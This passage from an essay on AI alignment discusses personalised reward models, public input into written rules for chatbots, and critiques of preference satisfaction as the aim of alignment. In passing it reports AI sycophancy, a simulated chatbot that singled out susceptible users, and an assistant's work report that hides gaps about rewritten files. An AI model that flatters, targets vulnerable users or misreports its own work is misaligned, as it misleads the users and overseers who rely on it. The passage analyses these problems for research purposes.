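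Suppose one shared function rewards religious comfort and another rewards practical advice. The religious reply scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and the secular reply scores 0 and 2. For a user who weights the functions 0.8 and 0.2, the religious reply is worth 1.6 and the secular one 0.4, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this user would choose the religious reply 77% of the time. A user with the weights reversed would choose the secular reply just as often.

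This works well when users want different things and their choices affect mainly themselves, but poorly for questions of fact, because the correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on which answer the patient likes. It can also make sycophancy worse. If the maintainer keeps rewarding answers that blame the tax module, a personal reward model will learn that she likes this explanation. Other users' corrections might have counteracted this in a shared model, but they would influence hers less.

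Personalisation can also harm people who never use the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' participants liked flattering advice about their conflicts, and it made them less willing to apologise. Their ratings did not measure what the other person in the conflict needed. A model that adapts to each user could also learn to single out susceptible users, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations did.

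A model that knows little about a new user may also guess their preferences from their country or religion. The wide variation within countries suggests that many of these guesses would be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a company should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising a model. If two raters disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, the researchers recommend fixing the question instead of building two reward models.

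These objections support limiting personalisation more than banning it. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose letting users adjust a model within limits set by governments and the company providing it. A user could ask for religious comfort or shorter answers, but not for a different drug dose.

### Public input to written rules

Someone still has to set those limits, and a company can invite the public to help. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. They then used AI feedback to train a model on the public's principles. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In Coyne's terms, the AI judge extends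 the public's judgment instead of the designers'.

*Collective alignment* describes an exercise in August 2025 in which OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec, its published rules for the models. People mostly agreed with the rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. The participants therefore gave OpenAI evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the result.

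People also agree more easily on written principles than on replies. Nearly everyone can support a rule that a chatbot should be compassionate, including people who want opposite replies to a message about grief. PRISM found a weak link between what people said they wanted and what they chose, which is a reason to test any public rule on real conversations before relying on it.

### Are preferences the right target?

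Methods that pool, separate or personalise preferences all assume that satisfying preferences is the goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this goal. They say the usual approach makes three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of one's preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

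They dispute the first assumption partly because a preference leaves out the content of the value behind it, as the maintainer's vote for Assistant A did. They also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone might think a frank reply is neither better nor worse than a gentle one, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the frank reply would make it the better one, yet the person may still be unable to choose.

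Lambert cites two economists with related doubts. Amartya Sen argued that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer. Albert Hirschman pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a user may enjoy flattery but wish they didn't.

Defenders can reply that these objections assume too narrow an idea of preference. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, by which he means everything a person might care about, including the welfare of others. On this view, a click is only weak evidence of what someone prefers, and developers can improve the evidence with critiques, separate scores and better questions. This reply answers the complaint about missing reasons well, but it is less convincing about values that can't be compared, because most of these methods still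 turn the evidence into one number.

The second assumption draws support from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person can compare any two options, never ranks options in a circle, and meets two further conditions on choices between gambles, one numerical scale can represent all their preferences. The rational choice is then the option with the highest expected score. Lambert says essentially none of the conditions hold for the preferences used in RLHF, which change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and are sometimes circular.

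Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that even a perfectly rational person need not meet the conditions. They add that the theory provides no way to tell which preferences are acceptable. Someone who consistently prefers to cheat customers can satisfy every condition.

The traditional defence of the theory is that people who break its rules can lose out. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with. But a person who can't compare two options can avoid such losses by turning down trades that would leave them worse off than before.

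A more modest defence is that developers don't need a theory of rationality, only scores that predict people's judgments well enough to improve a model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses a reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on. This defence justifies using the scores but gives no reason to think the highest-scoring reply is the best one, which developers assume when they optimise heavily for high scores.

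Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the third assumption with the view that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A bookkeeping assistant would then refuse to backdate an invoice even if its user and most raters wanted it to.

People also have preferences about the standards for a chatbot's replies, so those preferences would have to be combined too. That may be easier than combining preferences about individual replies. People who want different replies to a grieving user might agree that the chatbot should follow the user's lead on religion. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular reply had done so, and raters could do that.

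The two sides are therefore closer in practice than in theory. Developers already train on written rules, and a company that adopted role standards could keep its raters, reward model and training algorithm. It would mainly have to change the question it asks raters. Many raters might choose Assistant B's report if asked which they would rather receive, because it admits no gaps. But raters who had seen the eleven rewritten files would have a clear reason to choose Assistant A's if asked which report meets the standard for an engineer describing their own work.
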